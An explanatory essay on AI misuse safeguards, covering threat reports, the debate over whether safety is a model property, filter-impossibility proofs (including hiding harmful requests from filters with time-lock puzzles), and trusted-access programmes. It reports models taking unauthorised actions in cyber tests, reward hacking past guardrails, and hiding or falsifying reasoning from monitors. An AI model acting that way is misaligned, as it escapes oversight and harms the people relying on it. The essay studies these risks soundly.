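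Some filters let potentially dangerous work through by design. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, saying the aim was to find painkillers. The same tools could help design paralysing agents. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's biology filter let most of the work in both projects through because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The cases show a gap in the filter's coverage, but they don't show that anyone was hurt, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

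The alleged medical advice, if the states can prove it, also counts as harm from ordinary use, which includes asking health questions. Many of the sexualised images that Grok made in early 2026 count too, since users often got them just by asking.

### What threat reports leave out

A company can report only the misuse it finds. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable cases, not typical ones, so readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. The company also can't track an influence operation's material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on other platforms and public reporting to learn who saw it. The platform that resold Claude to virologists used a service that kept no record of its customers' conversations, so there was even less to investigate.

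Blocked attempts are usually missing from the public record. If a company reports 50 successful misuse cases, its safeguards may have stopped 50 other attempts or 50,000. Counting every blocked message would overstate the number of serious attempts, because many would be false positives and one person may try hundreds of times. A useful count would include each person or group once, and only if a reviewer had judged their requests to be serious attempts at harm.

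The lack of known cases involving a model is weak evidence that its safeguards work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But Fable was generally available for only about two of those nine months, and Mythos was never open to the public. Attackers may also have chosen models with weaker filters, or used Fable without being caught.

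Investigators who start with the victims can find misuse that AI companies miss. Google's threat reports draw on both monitoring of Gemini and the work of Mandiant, its incident response business. If outside investigators found 20 operations that used one company's model, and the company had already detected 15 of them, that would suggest it catches about 75% of such operations. The true rate would probably be lower, because operations that are easy for outsiders to find are often easy for the company to find too.

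### Why there has been no known catastrophe

None of these cases is a mass-casualty attack that a chatbot made possible. Safeguards may have prevented one, but such attacks are also difficult, and few people want to commit them. A simple formula separates these explanations:

expected catastrophes per year = serious attempts per year × share that get the help they need × share of those that succeed

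Three invented situations produce the same result:

| Main protection | Serious attempts per year | Get the help they need | Succeed with that help | Expected catastrophes per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong safeguards | 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Difficulty of the act | 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Rarity of intent | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 0.01 |

In each case there would be one catastrophe a century on average, so a few years without one would be normal. Those years wouldn't show that the risk is low. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate, two years without one would rule out only rates above about 1.5 a year, with 95% confidence. The most capable models have been available for much less than two years.

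The three situations call for different decisions. Removing the safeguards would raise the risk a hundredfold in the first situation but not at all in the other two, because everyone there already gets the help they need. In the second situation, a more capable model could sharply raise the risk by making the remaining steps easier.

Separating them requires data on each factor. Counting blocked attempts that reviewers have checked would help estimate how many people have serious intent, but it would miss anyone who never tried a chatbot or whose questions didn't look suspicious. Testing the complete set of safeguards would help estimate how many of these people get help. Controlled trials could indirectly measure how much that help adds by giving some participants an unrestricted model and others only ordinary resources, then comparing how well the two groups do on safe substitutes for the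 dangerous steps.

Anthropic's evidence here is limited. Its review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters blocked the work on stronger ones. The Yemeni group had help with software but its rocket test failed, so such help doesn't guarantee a working weapon.

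Open-weight models offer another way to judge whether safeguards explain the current lack of catastrophes. If versions without refusals became as capable as today's best closed models and serious attacks didn't increase over several years, that explanation would be less likely. If attacks did increase, investigators would have to establish which models the attackers used.

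## Can the model be the main place where safety is enforced?

Many of the people in these cases didn't have to break a safeguard, because each of their requests looked legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that better training can't solve this problem.

### The argument against relying on the model

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.
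2. The model can't see this, because an attacker can leave the real purpose out of the prompt or lie about it.
3. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones has to treat them alike, so it either refuses honest users or helps attackers.
4. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer "that can't be used for bad things". They consider jailbreaks potentially fixable, but argue that misuse doesn't require one. For example, someone can ask a model for a persuasive email and then use it for fraud without bypassing any refusal or filter.

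Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first included sexual images of non-consenting adults too, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether someone has consented. They still think it is worth refusing all requests for nudes, though not all requests for emails.

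This concession weakens the third step. A model can prevent misuse that it can't recognise if refusing every similar request costs little enough. A developer should refuse a type of request when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

Here p is the probability that the person asking will misuse the answer, H is the expected harm if they do, and V is the value of the answer to an honest user. The developer can apply this rule without knowing who sent a particular request.

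### A phishing email and a pathogen protocol

The rule can give different results for two requests that both depend on context, as in this example with invented numbers. The harm in the pathogen columns is based on the assumption that an answer gives a malicious user a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| | Persuasive email | Pathogen protocol, any user | Pathogen protocol, verified laboratory |
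|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of misuse (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected harm if misused (H) | $50 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected harm per request | $0.05 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Value to an honest user (V) | $1 | $500 | $500 |
| Better choice | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well for phishing. A phishing email may just mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many ordinary emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment or the linked web page, which the model never sees. Email scanners can check attachments and compare links with lists of dangerous web addresses, and they work just as well whether a person or a model wrote the email.

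The two argued in 2024 that the information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. They expected most questions along the way to be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist.

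The pathogen case looks weaker now. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, says leading models can already troubleshoot laboratory work, which is one of the hard parts. Anthropic's first biology filter for Claude Fable 5 also showed that a company will sometimes refuse requests on almost a whole subject, at least temporarily.

### O'Keefe's reply, and the debate since

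In a May 2024 reply called *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, argued that some outputs are dangerous in nearly any context, so it makes sense to stop the model from producing them. Other protections belong in the surrounding system or where people use the model, and deciding where to put each one takes case-by-case judgement.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some refusals, and O'Keefe accepts that many protections belong outside the model. They differ over how many outputs are dangerous enough to block for everyone. Working instructions for making a virus more transmissible are a good candidate for blocking, because few honest people need them from a public chatbot and a company could check those few individually.

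Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They added that an attack can consist entirely of harmless tasks, such as reading public profiles and writing messages, while the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's software. The hackers who used Claude Code for espionage later that year worked in much the same way.

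Narayanan and Kapoor agree that telling the model more about its users would help it judge intent, but they say it would break the security principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access it needs. A model with everyone's personal data would also be a new target for thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in refusals, which make misuse harder for casual attackers.

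Safety engineers have a similar debate. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car on the roads and in the weather where it will drive, with work on advanced AI models, which usually assesses the model apart from any particular use. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for policymakers, is closer to O'Keefe's view. It says a policy is more likely to work if its makers can identify the exact harm and who is best placed to prevent it.

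OpenAI has moved partway towards Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that in cybersecurity "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and their level of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. But OpenAI also made its biology and cybersecurity filters stricter that year, so it follows both approaches.

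### What filters can't guarantee

Two mathematical results set limits on filters, though each depends on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge text by its meaning. If an answer contains a computer program, the filter may have to work out what the program does. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide whether every program has it. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but decades of work on detecting malware suggest that the problem is hard in practice too.

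Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result that does apply to answers of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the answer, but the filter doesn't know whether there is a code or what it is.
- A coded answer is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it.

Suppose a model can give only two answers: A, which is harmless, and B, which is harmful. If the user and the model have agreed to swap them, A means B. A filter that receives only the answer can't rule out a swap, so it has to block both answers to be certain of stopping harm. The proof extends this to any number of answers, where the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

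The result covers filters that examine only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't apply to filters that also use the request, and that they didn't consider filters that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's newest published design uses both the request and the model's internal activity. Even such a filter can't catch someone who splits a project across separate conversations, though that attacker needs to know how the pieces fit together, and a novice often won't.

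Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, u and v, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

s = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

To find it, a solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and does the same to each result until they have done t squarings in total. Each step needs the previous result, so using more computers at once doesn't help. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut by dividing 2ᵗ by (u − 1)(v − 1), keeping the remainder e, and computing rᵉ mod n.

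For example, suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so n = 33, with r = 2 and t = 5. The solver's five steps give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The creator divides 2⁵ = 32 by 2 × 10 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 12, and then finds that 2¹² = 4,096 also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. With large primes and a t in the billions, the solver needs a long time but the creator still needs very little.

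In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a faster filter can't solve it in time and so can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter can't see inside the model. Under these conditions, there is at least one model that no such filter can protect. Ball and colleagues designed that model to decode hidden requests and obey them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

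They proved a similar result for filters that read answers, including filters that use more computation than the model. The result matters only when harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. If harm is easy to recognise, an answer filter is easy to build.

Neither result gives a practical filter's miss rate or the effort needed to beat it. A filter that fails in theory can still stop nearly all novices and take an expert days to beat. But Ball and colleagues warn against dismissing contrived examples. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a kind of flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

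The two teams draw opposite lessons. Glukhov and colleagues want companies to treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's judgement has to be part of the model itself. But proving that outside filters can fail doesn't show that developers can train good judgement into a model, and models trained to refuse have often recognised harm and complied anyway. The theorems also don't apply to protections that don't involve judging prompts, such as fixing the software an attacker wants to break into.

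### Why the model still matters

A refusal or filter can act on every exchange before the user receives the answer. Most other protections act later, as account monitoring did in the Claude Code espionage campaign. Acting before the answer arrives matters most when a single answer is enough to cause harm, as with a sexual image of a child.

The model also matters more when it works as an agent. Suppose a company lets an agent update its software overnight. The person who gave the instructions is honest and verified, so an identity check would not flag anything, and nobody reads each step. If the agent reads a malicious instruction or chooses a harmful shortcut, the only protections may be the model's judgement, its filters and any limits the company set in advance.

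Models aren't reliable enough to enforce safety alone. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The danger came from the models themselves, since no user was trying to misuse them. Agents therefore need both training to behave well and barriers that still work when that training fails.

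### Protections outside the model

| Protection | What it can see | Main costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | A user's identity, employer and stated purpose | Checks, delays, loss of privacy | Stolen accounts, dishonest insiders, honest people who can't qualify |
| Account monitoring | One account's requests over time | Storing and reviewing conversations | Acts late, misses work split across accounts or companies |
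| Limits on tools | The actions a model tries to take | A less useful agent | The job needs a dangerous tool, or the model escapes the limits |
| Patching software | Flaws, whoever might exploit them | Engineers' time, disruption from updates | Attackers find the flaw first, or owners don't update |
| DNA-synthesis screening | The genetic sequences a customer orders | Checks on every order | Unfamiliar sequences, suppliers that don't screen |

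Narayanan and Kapoor consider account monitoring a much easier technical problem than building safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests instead of one, and can sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter misuse. In 2024 they found almost no public evidence of how well monitoring worked. Companies have since described many cases, but not what share of misuse they catch.

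Limits on tools can give a much firmer guarantee. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system can't help anyone attack a power station, however capable its model is. But most customers want an agent that can do far more, and each added tool gives it another way to cause harm.

Patching a flaw protects against every attacker, including those who use open-weight models without refusals. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) notes that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them. OpenAI says that its Codex Security tool has contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. But S&P Global's *Mythos and Security* (2026) raises the concern that the number of new flaws could overwhelm the usual ways of patching them.

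Stricter refusals can slow defensive security work. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that guardrails and sending cybersecurity questions to weaker models also affect how well startups and independent researchers can develop new defences.

In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the points where an attacker has to buy materials. A DNA supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, whether or not the customer used AI. Screening can't stop someone who already has a sample of the pathogen, and attackers can order from the least careful supplier. It also doesn't prevent harms that need no materials, such as disinformation.

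### Trusted access in practice

Trusted access gives a company some of the context that the model lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed giving dual-use answers only to verified users, which should lead to fewer refusals of legitimate work and less help for attackers. In the pathogen example, verifying the laboratory changed the best decision from refusing to answering.

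OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for users who give more proof that they are defenders. Users in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security tasks and which can, for example, look for malware in compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered this model first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

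OpenAI offers two routes to its models for biology work. Vetted organisations can apply to use its main models for legitimate research, and in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks them for information about themselves and their planned work. The other route is GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-science model that OpenAI introduced in April 2026. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, describes a further programme that pays for vetted developers to use Rosalind to build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

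These programmes have costs for honest users:

- **Privacy.** Applicants have to identify themselves and describe their work. OpenAI may also restrict its more permissive cybersecurity models for customers who don't let it keep their data, because it then can't see how they use the model. A hospital or law firm with a duty of confidentiality could have to choose between that duty and the better model.
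- **Delay.** At launch, only qualified business customers in the United States could use GPT-Rosalind, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, almost five months later.
- **Unequal access.** Rosalind is for organisations, which excludes independent researchers. Countries can be left out too. A commentary on India's position, QOSHE's *The Making of a Mythos* (2026), warns of unequal access to models that find flaws in software the whole world uses, while India still has to update or replace its own ageing systems.

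OpenAI says it wants clear, objective criteria because it doesn't think anyone should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Governments may decide anyway, as the US did when it restricted Fable and Mythos in June. Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted published rules instead of case-by-case decisions. One startup founder warned that AI companies could game any benchmark the rules relied on.

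Companies also can't learn what users intend by verifying who they are. A vetted virologist can still have bad motives, and a thief can use a vetted company's account. Trusted access therefore still needs monitoring, and the model still has to refuse requests that no legitimate user would need to make. Trusted access also matters less once an open-weight model can do the same work.

### Can the strongest models be released at all?

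*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

The employees' concerns go beyond misuse by customers. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such cheating, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

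Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products made with their help. Some employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. Marks, an Anthropic researcher, had made a similar complaint on resigning in September. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

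Mills's sources are anonymous, so we can't tell what share of employees hold these views. But neither company denied the problem in the responses Mills quotes. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

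Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but Anthropic says this "doesn't make it safe". By August 2026 the company was using an unreleased model heavily for programming, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). A model used this way may be able to change the company's code, including the code for its safeguards, and neither customer identity checks nor DNA suppliers would prevent this.

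If these employees are right, the model can't be the main safeguard, because it is what the safeguards have to control. Ball and colleagues' assumption that the model is untrustworthy would also become more realistic, so a company couldn't count on a faster outside filter to catch everything. The company would have to depend more on limiting what the model can access and on being willing not to use it.
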